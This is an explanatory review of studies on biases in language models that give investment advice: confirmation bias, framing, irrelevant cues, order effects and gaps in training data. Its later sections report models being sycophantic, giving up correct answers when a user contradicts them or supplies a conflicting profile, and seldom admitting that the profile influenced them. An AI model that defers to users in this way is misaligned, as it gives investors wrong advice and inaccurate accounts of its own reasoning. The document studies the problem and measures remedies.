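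In one example, a model that usually chose to buy the oil-services company Halliburton was given one argument for buying and two for selling, each worth 5%, and still answered "buy". The answer has some justification, because the favourable argument concerned profit margins across the whole company, while one of the opposing arguments concerned a single division. The model's explanation included this contrast.

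A separate test strengthened the opposing arguments instead of adding more. It contrasted the views of momentum investors, who expect a recent price trend to continue, and contrarian investors, who expect it to reverse. All six models chose the contrarian view more often, although the difference was not statistically significant for Gemini-2.5-flash or Mistral-24B. The researchers then raised the price change predicted by the argument that each model tended to reject. Even when that argument predicted a 15% move and the other predicted 5%, most models switched sides in fewer than 60% of trials. Gemini-2.5-flash, which had almost no preference between the styles, switched most often.

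Lee and colleagues conclude that preferences often harden into confirmation bias, since the models with the strongest preferences were the hardest to move.

### When holding firm is reasonable

Whether it is a mistake not to flip depends on how confident the model was to begin with and how much the new arguments are worth. Bayes' rule combines the two:

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

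The odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 0.70 probability that the invented company Calder Pumps is a good buy. The odds are 0.70 ÷ 0.30, or about 2.33. Suppose also that each argument for buying multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each argument against divides them by 1.5. Equal numbers of arguments cancel out and leave the probability at 0.70. A surplus of arguments against buying lowers it as follows:

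| Surplus of arguments against buying | Probability that Calder is a good buy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.41 |

An analyst who has to choose between buying and selling should therefore still buy after hearing three arguments against and two in favour. Even if the arguments against outnumbered those in favour by two, the analyst should still buy, though only just. A colleague who gave the arguments the same weight but started at 0.55 would switch to selling after a surplus of one argument against, because the probability would fall to 0.45. The first analyst looks stubborn by comparison, but both have handled the evidence correctly.

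The link between strong preferences and low flip rates, and the sharp drop in flip rates once supporting arguments joined the opposing ones, would therefore appear even if no model had confirmation bias. Adding two supporting arguments to three opposing ones reduces the surplus of opposing arguments from three to one.

Lee and colleagues also measured how uncertain two of the models were, using the probabilities they assigned to the words "buy" and "sell". DeepSeek-V3 was confident when the arguments were balanced and became much less so when most of them opposed its preference. GPT-4.1 started out uncertain and became more confident. The researchers suggest that DeepSeek-V3 experienced something like cognitive dissonance, but ordinary updating also produces this pattern. For example, a belief becomes less certain when its probability falls from 0.90 to 0.60, but more certain when it falls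 from 0.50 to 0.30.

A model with confirmation bias gives more weight to arguments that support its prior belief than to arguments against it. Suppose a model favours Calder and multiplies the odds by 1.5 for each argument in Calder's favour, but divides them by only 1.2 for each argument against. Two arguments of each kind would then raise the probability from 0.70 to 0.78, although balanced evidence should leave it unchanged. To detect this, researchers must ask the model for a probability both before and after it reads the arguments. Lee and colleagues recorded only the decisions made after reading, so their preference score may combine the effects of a prior belief and uneven weighting.

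The results of the test with stronger arguments are harder to explain away. Anyone who accepted the stated numbers would side with the argument predicting a 15% move over the one predicting 5%, unless they strongly believed in contrarian investing. The models that kept their original view either had that belief or gave the numbers too little weight, and both are flaws in an analyst.

Holding firm to a prior belief is also a fault if the belief has no basis. A mild lean toward buying large American companies is defensible, since their shares have risen over most long periods. A stronger belief needs to be checked against some record of the truth, which is seldom possible with share recommendations but is possible with salaries. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) used salaries to test whether models overrate anything connected with artificial intelligence.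 In American government records, AI jobs paid 2.7% more than closely matched jobs. When the researchers changed only the job title to the AI one, eleven models raised their salary estimates by 10% on average, greatly exaggerating a real difference.

The same models included AI in 41% of their lists of five recommended investments. There is no record of how often AI deserved to be on those lists, so the figure measures how often the models recommended it but can't establish a bias.

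### Starting point or weak response?

A follow-up experiment comes close to separating the two explanations for stubbornness. *Your AI, On a Dial* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on the same 427 companies with the same kind of balanced arguments. It used a signed score, which is positive when a model bought more often than it sold.

A strong lean toward buying is common but not universal. Llama-4-Scout scored +0.62 and Qwen3-8B +0.58, so both chose "buy" in about four out of five decisions. DeepSeek-R1-14B, which writes out its reasoning before answering, scored +0.10. Gemma-4-12B and Mistral-24B were almost exactly balanced.

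Park and colleagues then varied the mix of evidence from four sell arguments and no buy arguments to the reverse, and fitted a curve to each model's scores:

score = tanh(k × (x − d))

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from -1 to +1, and x is the balance of the arguments. The value d is the balance at which the model buys and sells equally often, so it measures the starting point. The steepness of the curve, k, measures how strongly the model responds to evidence.

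| Model | Balance at which buying and selling are equal (d) | Response to evidence (k) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | -0.35 | 1.81 |
| Llama-4-Scout | -0.32 | 2.08 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | -0.04 | 1.56 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.00 | 2.82 |
| Mistral-24B | +0.02 | 1.90 |

Llama-4-Scout responded to evidence slightly more strongly than Mistral-24B, but it started with a lean toward buying, while Mistral-24B had no lean. If x runs from -1 (only sell arguments) to +1 (only buy arguments), which fits the models' scores on balanced evidence, Llama-4-Scout and Qwen3-8B needed about two sell arguments for every buy argument to become indifferent. With three sell arguments and one buy argument, the curve implies that Llama-4-Scout still bought about 32% of the time, compared with 12% for Mistral-24B.

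The formula also has the form that Bayes' rule would predict. It implies that each equal step in the balance of arguments multiplies the odds of a "buy" answer by the same factor, whether the step supports or opposes the model's initial preference. All five curves fit very closely. For Llama-4-Scout, the resistance to counter-evidence that Lee and colleagues observed therefore looks mostly like a strong initial preference for buying, with little sign that the model gives opposing arguments less weight. However, the curve pools choices across all the companies and comes from only a few evidence mixes, so the model could still weigh supporting and opposing arguments somewhat differently.

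An investor gets the wrong recommendation whether the model has a fixed lean or ignores bad news. A fixed lean can in principle be offset, but a model that ignores bad news needs a more drastic remedy.

The lean was difficult to offset by instruction. In one test, Park and colleagues hid each company's name and ticker. In another, they told each model either that it had favoured "buy" in earlier testing and should correct for this, or that it had shown no strong lean.

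| Model | Original score | Company name hidden | Told about its test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.58 | +0.40 | +0.49 |
| Llama-4-Scout | +0.62 | 0.00 | -0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | +0.10 | +0.03 | +0.67 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.00 | +0.29 | +0.86 |
| Mistral-24B | -0.03 | +0.65 | +1.00 |

Hiding the company's name completely removed Llama-4-Scout's lean, as expected if the lean came from beliefs about particular companies. Qwen3-8B kept most of its lean, so it seems inclined to answer "buy" whatever the company. Gemma-4-12B and Mistral-24B, more surprisingly, were balanced when they saw the names and leaned only when the names were hidden. The prompt without names also included an instruction to rely only on the financial evidence, so the missing name may not be the only cause of these changes.

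Telling the models about their test results was worse. Llama-4-Scout overcorrected and began to favor selling, while Mistral-24B chose to buy every time after being told it was roughly balanced.

The method that worked for all five models was adjusting a single neuron, one of the many internal values a network computes as it processes text. Adding a fixed amount to the right neuron steadily shifted a model from selling toward buying, or the reverse, and the researchers could choose the amount so that balanced evidence produced balanced decisions. This requires access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models do not have.

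Adjusting the neuron also changed how the model did research. Qwen3-8B received the names of 417 companies. For each one, it wrote search queries about the latest earnings call, chose four passages to open and wrote a short memo. After the researchers moved the neuron to its neutral setting, the share of queries looking for bad news rose by 88% relative to the original model, the share of negative material in the opened passages rose by 41%, and the memos' emphasis on such material rose by 74%. A bullish model may therefore never see the counter-evidence that it would be given in a balanced test. However, the neuron could have affected each stage separately, so the experiment does not prove that the initial lean caused the one-sided search.

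### The forced choice and the invented evidence

Neither experiment allowed the models to answer "hold", the natural response to evenly matched arguments. Park and colleagues explicitly ruled it out in their prompt and asked for "the direction the evidence leans toward", although the evidence did not lean either way. In its reasoning about Exxon Mobil, DeepSeek-R1-14B described the positive and negative points as balanced, then chose to buy because strong earnings might matter more than temporary operating problems.

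A forced choice can make a slight preference look like a strong one. If a model puts the probability of a good investment at 0.51 and always picks the more likely option, it will answer "buy" ten times out of ten and receive the maximum score. Without the forced choice, it might have held the share or bought very little of it. Letting the models state a probability would distinguish slight preferences from strong ones.

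Even then, the stated probability might not match the recommendation. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, showed GPT an irrelevant picture before asking it to choose between a stock and a bond. In one example with a negative picture, the model estimated an 80% chance that the stock was the good kind, but its advice did not follow from that estimate. Testing a model's probability estimates can therefore give different results from testing its advice, so an audit should include both.

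The invented arguments all state the same 5% effect, but some may be more plausible than others. If Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote more convincing buy arguments for technology companies than for chemical companies, every model might seem to prefer technology. Uneven plausibility can't explain why Llama-4-Scout and Mistral-24B reached such different scores from arguments produced in the same way, so the differences between models are more reliable than the differences between sectors. Lee and colleagues chose Gemini-2.5-Pro to keep the model that wrote the arguments separate from the six under test, but one of those six, Gemini-2.5-flash, belongs to the same family.

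Using real documents avoids artificial arguments, but the evidence for and against each company is no longer balanced. In the filings study described in the previous section, Asaad and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1 gave energy companies its lowest average scores in every role except the long-only investor. It gave real estate companies its most favourable scores. The low energy scores could reflect a prejudice against the sector or what energy companies reported between 2013 and 2024, when the oil price collapsed twice. Without equal evidence on both sides, it is impossible to tell which explanation is right.

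Lee and colleagues acknowledge a further difficulty with newer models. A model that reasons step by step can add up the stated percentages and answer according to the total. It could pass the test this way and still favour a famous company in a real report, where the facts aren't labelled with their effects on the share price. The five models in the 2026 replication are also far weaker than the best commercial models of late 2026. Live trading gives some sign that newer commercial models differ in outlook too. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that in one contest with identical instructions, Claude mostly bet on rising prices, while Gemini readily bet on falling ones. Such contests can't show whether the difference comes from prior beliefs, skill or appetite for risk.

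### Same news, different company

A simpler way to find a model's beliefs about companies is to change only the company name in a news story. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Rational Investors?*, put the names of 600 listed Chinese companies into the same 24 news items and 10 exchanges between companies and investors. They converted amounts of money into percentages so that an event such as a fine would be equally serious for a large firm and a small one. Most of the 23 models scored the same story differently depending on the company named.

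Extra training on financial text did not help, and models that had it varied more from company to company than the general models they were built from. Some models also favoured or penalized whole industries. ChatGLM2-6B, for example, consistently gave low scores to media and defence companies.

Zhou and colleagues found almost no relationship between a company's size and its score, while Lee and colleagues reported a preference for large companies. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because the two studies measured different things. A model can answer more consistently about large firms without rating them higher. The studies also covered different countries and mostly different models, so it is still unclear whether models have a size bias.

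### ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Chinese companies

Some of a model's prior beliefs come from gaps in its training text. Cao, Wang and Yi (2026), in *When LLMs Go Abroad*, asked ChatGPT 4.1 and DeepSeek R1 to forecast the share prices and earnings of 4,978 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. The forecasts were for 31 December 2024, about six months after both models' training data ended, so neither model could have learned the answers in training.

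ChatGPT, the American model, was more optimistic than DeepSeek about Chinese companies. Its price forecasts were higher by 2.4 yuan on average, about 12.5% of the average share price, and its earnings forecasts were higher by an amount equal to 68% of average actual earnings. ChatGPT was also less accurate, with errors 12% larger than DeepSeek's for prices and 68% larger for earnings.

Cao and colleagues traced the gap to news coverage. ChatGPT was most optimistic, relative to the other model, about companies whose bad news had appeared mainly in Chinese media. It was the more pessimistic of the two when the news that American media had missed was mostly good. The gap was about 30% smaller for prices and 55% smaller for earnings among Chinese companies that also had shares listed in the United States, and therefore more coverage in English.

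The researchers then gave both models summaries of two years of Chinese news about each company. The gap between the models' forecasts became statistically indistinguishable from zero. DeepSeek's answers hardly changed, while ChatGPT's became less optimistic, which suggests that only ChatGPT had lacked this information.

This result alone doesn't establish what caused the original difference, because giving two models the same large body of text might bring their answers together whatever the cause. But the models also agreed closely about American companies and about invented companies with Chinese-sounding names. General optimism about anything Chinese should have shown up with the invented names, so missing information is the most likely cause.

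ChatGPT's behaviour here was close to the opposite of confirmation bias, because it was no longer optimistic once it was given the relevant facts. Prior beliefs should matter most when the prompt contains little evidence. The news summaries were long and specific, whereas the models in the balanced-argument experiments were given only a few invented sentences.

Giving the model local news is also safer than lowering every forecast for a Chinese company. ChatGPT's forecasts were too optimistic on average, but the direction of the error depended on which news was missing from the training text, and users rarely know what is missing.

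## Framing: the same figures presented as good or bad news

Suppose an asset manager starts the year with 500 clients and 30 of them leave. The marketing department reports that 94% of clients stayed, while a sceptical analyst writes that 6% left. A model asked how well the firm keeps its clients should give the same answer whichever report it is given.

### When two descriptions are equivalent

*When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) defines two descriptions as logically equivalent if each must be true whenever the other is. "94% stayed" and "6% left" are equivalent as long as they cover the same clients over the same period. "94% of clients stayed" and "the firm lost its largest client" can both be true of one firm, but they are not equivalent because they give the reader different information. Choosing between them is selective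 emphasis, and readers have good reason to judge the firm differently depending on which one they see.

According to *Framing Matters* (2026), research on language models tends to mix framing with persuasion or with changes in the facts, so a reported "framing effect" may be due to one of those instead. The table separates the main cases.

| Change to the prompt | Example | Does it add information? | Should the assessment of the firm change? |
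|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent wording | "94% of clients stayed" or "6% of clients left" | No | No |
| Order | The same two firms, listed either way round | No | No |
| Irrelevant addition | A wedding photograph above the accounts | Yes, but nothing about the firm | No |
| Selective emphasis | The 94% figure or the loss of the largest client | Yes | Yes, if the reader sees nothing else |
| Fact about the investor | "I cannot afford losses" | Yes | No, though the advice may |

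Logically equivalent descriptions can still imply different things. People rate ground beef more highly when the label reads "75% lean" than when it reads "25% fat". One explanation, described by Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), is that "75% lean" implies that beef is usually less lean. *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* (Sher and McKenzie, 2006) presents new evidence for McKenzie and Nelson's 2003 hypothesis that speakers tend to mention whatever has increased relative to some reference point. If so, "6% left" suggests that departures are up. Sher and McKenzie call two descriptions information equivalent only if a listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them.

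A model trained on human writing may have learned to make such inferences, and they may be correct when the sentence comes from someone who knows the firm. In an experiment, the researcher writes both versions, so the choice of wording reveals nothing about the firm, but the model cannot detect this. Adding last year's retention rate to both versions would leave much less to infer.

### Changes in the recommendation

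In *Managing LLM Bias in Investing*, CFA Institute tested how nine OpenAI models responded to identical financial information presented positively or negatively. Each model received 900 prompts, for a total of 8,100, covering ten investment scenarios that included credit defaults, concentration risk and stress tests. Framing most strongly and consistently affected assessments of client retention and drawdowns. A drawdown is a fund's fall from its highest value to a later low, so a fund with a 12% drawdown can also be described as having kept 88% of its peak value. The study tested only OpenAI models, so it cannot show whether other developers' models react similarly.

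*Testing how AI makes investment-related decisions* (Schmitt, 2026) describes a university study in which Keshavarz, Seagraves and Sirmans put 25 investment questions to 48 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. One question described a bond with a 90% chance of keeping its investment-grade rating, and a matching question described a bond with a 10% chance of losing it. The models were much more likely to recommend an investment when the wording was positive.

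Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) show the size of such effects most clearly in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*. They wrote 240 scenarios about health, finance, education and careers, and legal disputes, then varied the probability of success and the wording to produce 2,880 prompts for seven models. In one scenario, someone was considering investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's start-up. One version gave a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome, and another gave a 40% chance that the investment would not lead to one. The models could recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

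Pooled over all four subjects, the recommendation differed between the two wordings in 32.4% of cases, but it switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63%. In 92% of the cases that differed, stating the chance of failure moved the recommendation down one step, from "yes" to "uncertain" or from "uncertain" to "no". A framing test for share recommendations should therefore count moves from "buy" to "hold", because counting only moves from "buy" to "sell" could miss most of the effect.

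Random variation explains little of this. When Zhang and colleagues repeated identical prompts with three of the models, the answers differed 7.1% of the time, compared with 34.3% when the wording changed. The effect varied by model. GPT-4o-mini changed its recommendation in 63% of cases, GPT-5 in 33% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 23%. The effect was also larger at worse odds. Bad-news wording raised the models' risk ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, by 0.54 when the chance of success was 20%, but by only 0.11 when it was 80%. Framing may therefore affect assessments of speculative investments more than those of safe ones.

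### Certain losses and gambles

Psychologists' best-known framing experiments use a different task, a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. People tend to take the certain option when the wording is about gains and to gamble when it is about losses. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) included a financial version. An organization with a $600,000 reserve fund at risk can either preserve $200,000 for certain or take a chance of between 10% and 50% of preserving everything, and otherwise lose it all. Another version described the same options as losses. The other scenarios were a disease outbreak, a storm and a wildfire.

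All six models followed the human pattern of choosing the safe option less often when the wording was about losses. Over the four scenarios, the gap between gain and loss wording was 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 79 for Llama 4 Maverick. When the researchers paraphrased the original scenarios but kept the numbers and the gain or loss framing, the gap varied by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model.

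Chandramouli and Gernand tested whether the effect fades when models have more to read than a single paragraph, by letting them open up to four information cards on matters such as cost, timing and the worst case. With four cards, the gap fell to 4 points for GPT-4.1, but it was still 32 points for Llama 4 Maverick and grew from 60 to 66 for GPT-4o-mini. The reductions are hard to interpret, because most of the cards gave reasons to avoid the gamble and could have pushed the models toward the safe option whatever the wording. A model given a whole filing could therefore still be swayed by a slanted opening sentence.

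McKenzie and colleagues would question whether these inconsistent choices are errors. If neither option is better, a person may reasonably choose one today and the other tomorrow. The reserve fund fits this description well, since the gamble preserves between $60,000 and $300,000 on average, depending on the true odds. The argument is less reassuring for a firm that advises thousands of clients, because two clients in the same position would receive different recommendations if one wrote "preserve" and the other wrote "lose".

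A model can also be sensitive to framing even when its choices barely change. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a decision model called Jev, which returns a probability for each option. Jev chose the certain option in all 500 trials with gain wording and in 485 of 500 with loss wording, but loss wording raised the probability it assigned to the gamble by 34 percentage points on average. In an edited version of the scenario, loss wording lowered that probability by 11 points, so one scenario is not enough to establish even the direction of the effect.

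The evidence on newer models is mixed. Keshavarz, Seagraves and Sirmans found them less susceptible to framing but more strongly averse to losses. Chandramouli and Gernand tested only models that answer directly, but they cite a study of 20 models in which those that reason before answering were largely unaffected by gain and loss wording. Yet GPT-5 changed a third of its recommendations in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. The results may differ because a model can use calculation to compare a certain sum with a gamble. The start-up question gives the chance of success but not how much the investor could win or lose, so the model has to assume those amounts.

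### An irrelevant picture

Zheng tested a cue that contained no financial information. Eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, each played 100 investment games of six rounds. In every round the model chose between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that either paid $10 or lost $10. A "good" stock had a 75% chance of paying $10, and a "bad" one had a 25% chance. The stock's type stayed the same throughout a game, so the model could gradually work out which it had.

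Before each choice, the model saw a picture of, for example, a successful marriage proposal or a defeated sports team, and described the memories the picture evoked. The model was told that the picture had nothing to do with the investment. After choosing, it learned what the stock had paid and estimated the probability that the stock was good.

This design has a right answer, unlike most framing experiments. If p is the probability that the stock is good, the chance of receiving $10 is 0.25 + 0.5p, and the chance of losing $10 is 0.75 − 0.5p. The average payoff is therefore:

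expected payoff of the stock = 10 × (0.25 + 0.5p) − 10 × (0.75 − 0.5p) = 10p − 5

The stock beats the $3 bond only if p is above 0.8. At a probability of 0.5, the stock pays nothing on average.

The models chose the stock less than 40% of the time after the most negative pictures and about 52% of the time after the most positive. Zheng's headline figure, an increase of 16.8 percentage points, comes from a regression on ten groups of pictures, ordered from most negative to most positive. Each step up added 1.68 points, which Zheng multiplied by ten. Ten groups have only nine steps between them, so 15.1 points would be a fairer figure for the full range.

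The models' average probability estimate stayed close to 0.50 whatever the picture, and the estimates closely tracked the correct answers from Bayes' rule. The pictures therefore changed the models' choices much more than their estimates. At the same stated probability, a model was more likely to pick the stock after a positive picture than after a negative one.

More positive pictures widened the gap between the models' estimates and their choices, but they were not its only cause. The gap remained when Zheng removed the pictures, and also when the prompt told the models to base their choice only on their stated probability. The pictures seem to have swayed decisions that were already only loosely connected to the estimates. The answer format may partly explain this loose connection, because the models had to reply with the single word "stock" or "bond" and had no room to work out that the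 threshold was 0.8. Both the effect of the pictures and the gap were smaller in the GPT-5 models.

In the main experiment, the model gave its estimate at the end of the round, after making its choice and seeing the payoff. When Zheng instead asked for the estimate directly after the picture, the picture had a small but statistically significant effect on it. Part of the difference between beliefs and choices may therefore come from how recently the model had described the picture.

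When the payoffs are known, an analyst can avoid the gap by asking the model only for the probability and calculating the recommendation with a fixed rule. In Zheng's experiment, choices based strictly on the stated probabilities would have earned significantly more than the models' actual choices.

### Order, format and background

The order of the options should also make no difference. In *The Hidden Beta in LLM Recommendations*, Brassart and Edelstein, of the firm Hafnium, asked GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.7 to choose between pairs of assets such as copper and the S&P 500. By their count, the models favoured whichever asset came first in 15% of cases, though Opus 4.7 did so in only 5%. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes a similar check, in which swapping the order of two business models changed their ratings. The shift was more visible in GPT-4o and o4-mini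 than in the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Both tests were small, but users can easily detect order effects and average them out by running the prompt in both orders.

Brassart and Edelstein also varied the type of document they requested. When the models wrote a committee note, they followed the asset's Sharpe ratio (its return relative to its risk) in 90% of cases. When they wrote a risk memo, they relied much more on the accompanying narrative. Brassart and Edelstein regard the two prompts as economically equivalent, but that is debatable because a risk memo has a different purpose, and a human analyst writing one might also look harder at the story behind the numbers. The result shows that the requested format can change the recommendation, but it is not a pure framing effect.

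Other experiments clearly add information to the prompt. Keshavarz and colleagues gave the models everything they needed to value a share, then added that it had traded at $50 a year earlier. The old price influenced the valuations, an effect known as anchoring. In the experiments on financial claims described earlier, Liu and colleagues also varied the market in which the imagined investor worked. Descriptions of emerging Asian markets tended to make the models worse at judging whether claims were true, while descriptions of Europe and the United States had smaller effects. These prompts were not equivalent, since they described different investors, but the judgments should still have stayed the same because whether a claim is true does not depend on who reads it.

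Some additions to a prompt should change the answer. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) changed only a household's answer to a question about its tolerance for risk. This moved the recommended allocation to stocks by 10.5 to 16.3 percentage points on average, depending on the model, while repeating the same prompt moved it by 0.6 to 4.2 points. It is debatable whether the models reacted too strongly, but a client would want the advice to change somewhat.

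### Giving both versions of the figure

In the CFA Institute study, telling the models to avoid bias or defining framing bias in the prompt did little to reduce it. Framing bias fell most when a person rewrote the prompt to include both the positive and the negative perspective. Using a separate model to detect and restructure slanted prompts also worked in most cases. This did not outperform human rewriting, but it was faster and would be easier to use on a large scale.

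Zhang and colleagues compared similar remedies on three models. Without any remedy, the wording changed 34.2% of recommendations. Telling the models to identify both probabilities and ignore the positive or negative phrasing reduced this to 22.8%. Stating both probabilities in the prompt ("60% … 40%") reduced it to 6.7%.

The last method states both probabilities in a standard sentence, which makes the good-news and bad-news versions the same prompt. The remaining 6.7% is about what one would expect from asking an identical question twice. The method makes the advice consistent, which is valuable, but this does not show that the model now weighs the chance of failure correctly. The standard sentence also always put the positive outcome first, so the test could not detect any effect of that order.

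Bini, Cong and colleagues found that prompting models to make rational decisions reduced their biases on a range of economic and financial questions. The content of an instruction may matter more than whether one is given. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) studied how opinions expressed by the user influence models, a problem covered in the next section. They found that a plain instruction not to be sycophantic could backfire, while worked examples of considering the opposite view nearly eliminated this influence in most models.

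Restating a figure both ways cannot correct selective emphasis. A screening model can use subtraction to turn "94% of clients stayed" into "94% stayed and 6% left", but it cannot add that the 6% included the firm's largest client unless that fact is in the material it receives.

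## Agreeing with the user or with an analyst's rating

Unlike a change of wording, a user's opinion can add information. If someone who has sold industrial pumps for twenty years thinks the invented company Calder Pumps is in trouble, a model that disregards the remark is ignoring evidence. The model is sycophantic only if it changes its conclusion more than the remark justifies.

### What an opinion is worth

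Bayes' rule applies to opinions as well as arguments. Suppose a model starts with a 0.50 probability that Calder is a good buy, and the user's calls on similar shares are right 60% of the time. Hearing this user say "buy" multiplies the odds by 0.60 ÷ 0.40, or 1.5, which raises the probability to 0.60. Moving to 0.80 would be an overreaction, and staying at 0.50 would be an underreaction. If the user is right only half the time, the probability should not change. The prompt seldom includes the user's record. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) notes that the quantities Bayes' rule needs are usually unknown in ordinary conversation, so nobody can say exactly how far the model should move.

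*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) compares three things a user might add after a question: a wrong answer followed by "Are you sure?", a reference note containing relevant facts, and the same facts introduced with "I think". A good model would resist the first, which offers no supporting facts, and accept the other two. As the title indicates, measures that make a model resist pressure can also make it worse at accepting real evidence.

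How far a model should move also depends on how certain it was. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, gave seven models multiple-choice exam questions, repeating each question 50 or 100 times. They counted a model as certain on a question if it gave the same answer every time. Then they suggested a new, incorrect option and asked the model whether to switch. On business questions, GPT-5.4 switched in 13.9% of cases where it had been certain and 29.9% where it had not. On economics questions, the figures were 5.5% and 21.9%.

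Someone who is unsure has more reason to consider a suggestion, so some of the extra switching may be sensible even though the suggestions were wrong. Switching after giving the same answer fifty times is much harder to defend, because the user offered no argument.

### Comparing the user with a stranger

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, avoid having to decide how much weight an opinion deserves by attributing the same opinion to two different people. They ask a model for a probability three times: with no opinion in the prompt, with an opinion from a named third party, and with the same opinion from the user ("I believe"). The change from the first probability to the second shows how much the model shifts for anyone's opinion. Any further change in the third comes from the opinion being the user's.

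They measure the movement in log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds:

user effect = log odds with the user's belief − log odds with the third party's belief

Suppose a model gives Calder a 0.50 chance of being a good buy when the prompt includes no opinion, 0.60 when a stranger called Emma likes the shares, and 0.70 when the user does. The log odds are 0, 0.41 and 0.85, so the user effect, the difference between the last two, is 0.44. Nothing in the prompt suggests that the user knows more than Emma, so this part of the shift has no basis in evidence.

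The models in the experiment predicted how conversations would end and judged whether actions were moral or culturally acceptable. None of the tasks were financial. The table gives the average shifts when the researchers asked the models directly for a probability.

| Model | Shift for a third party's belief | Further shift for the user's belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
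| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | -0.08 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | -0.04 | 1.16 |

All six models shifted their answers more when a view came from the user than when it came from a stranger, but the size of the gap varied greatly. Most of GPT-4o mini's shift also occurred when the view came from the stranger, and a test without that comparison would have counted the whole shift as sycophancy. The smallest Llama model's answers didn't shift toward the stranger's view, but its odds roughly tripled when the view was the user's.

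The comparison doesn't detect whether a model trusts strangers too much, because the subtraction removes that excess trust. The third-party condition may also contain some sycophancy, since a user who quotes only one opinion probably shares it, as Atwell and colleagues point out. And a real user may deserve more weight than a stranger, as the pump seller does.

The second measure compares the model's answer with the one that Bayes' rule implies from the model's own stated probabilities. That reference answer ignores the user's opinion, treating it as worthless. By this measure, deferring to the user increased the error when a model had already overreacted to the evidence and reduced it when the model had underreacted, though the reduction did not come from better reasoning.

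### "I think", "we think" and "an expert said"

Small changes in how a user states a claim can matter more than who the user is. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, asked 14 open-weight models about 42,000 factual questions and added correct or incorrect opinions in 21 phrasings. When X was incorrect, "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" reduced average accuracy the most, by 0.29, to 0.28. Attributing the wrong answer to an expert in the field had the second-largest effect, lowering it by 0.16. Hesitant opinions ("I am not very sure") had the least influence.

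The result for "we" may be partly due to a misunderstanding. The prompt states what "we" think and then asks what "we" think, so a model that repeats X has answered the literal question.

A careful person would discount a hesitant opinion and give more weight to an expert's. But the models hardly distinguished users who called themselves experts from those who said they were not, with accuracy differing by at most 0.02. Guo and colleagues, by contrast, found that models yielded more readily to users who seemed to be experts. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports that claims attributed to experts sway models far more than users' own opinions, which fits the 0.16 effect that Seo and colleagues measured for an outside expert. Seo and colleagues attribute the weak effect of users' authority to their questions, which all had a single verifiable answer, whereas earlier studies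 often included disputable ones.

### Contradictions and profiles in financial questions

*The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence from finance. All six authors work for Writer, an AI vendor, though none of the eight models they tested is Writer's. They used two sets of questions with known answers. FinanceBench questions come with passages from company filings and require a fact or calculation. For Finance Agent questions, the model has to find the material itself using software tools.

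The researchers put pressure on the models in two main ways. In the contradiction test, the user rejected the model's answer, proposed an incorrect one and asked it to try again. In the profile test, the prompt instead contained background on the user that conflicted with the correct answer. The table gives the share of correct answers on FinanceBench and how often the models acknowledged that the profile had influenced them.

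| Model | No pressure | Contradiction | Profile | Profile, after filtering | Influence acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 26% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.45 or 0.62 | 0.71 | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 41% |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 26% |
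| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 23% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.65 | 30% |

(Zhao and colleagues give two different figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a profile.)

Six of the eight models lost 0.13 or less when contradicted, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost almost half its correct answers. Telling a model that it was wrong without proposing another answer did even less harm, and GPT-5.2 improved slightly on its second attempt.

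Profiles hurt performance much more. A harmless profile, such as one describing a user who likes two decimal places, left every model at 0.80 or above, so the drop was not caused simply by adding background information.

The pattern is weaker on Finance Agent. Contradicting the model lowered the average score from 0.52 to 0.37, nearly as much as adding a user profile, which lowered it to 0.32. Claude Opus 4.5 kept its full score on this benchmark when the profile was in the prompt, although the paper states that no model was robust.

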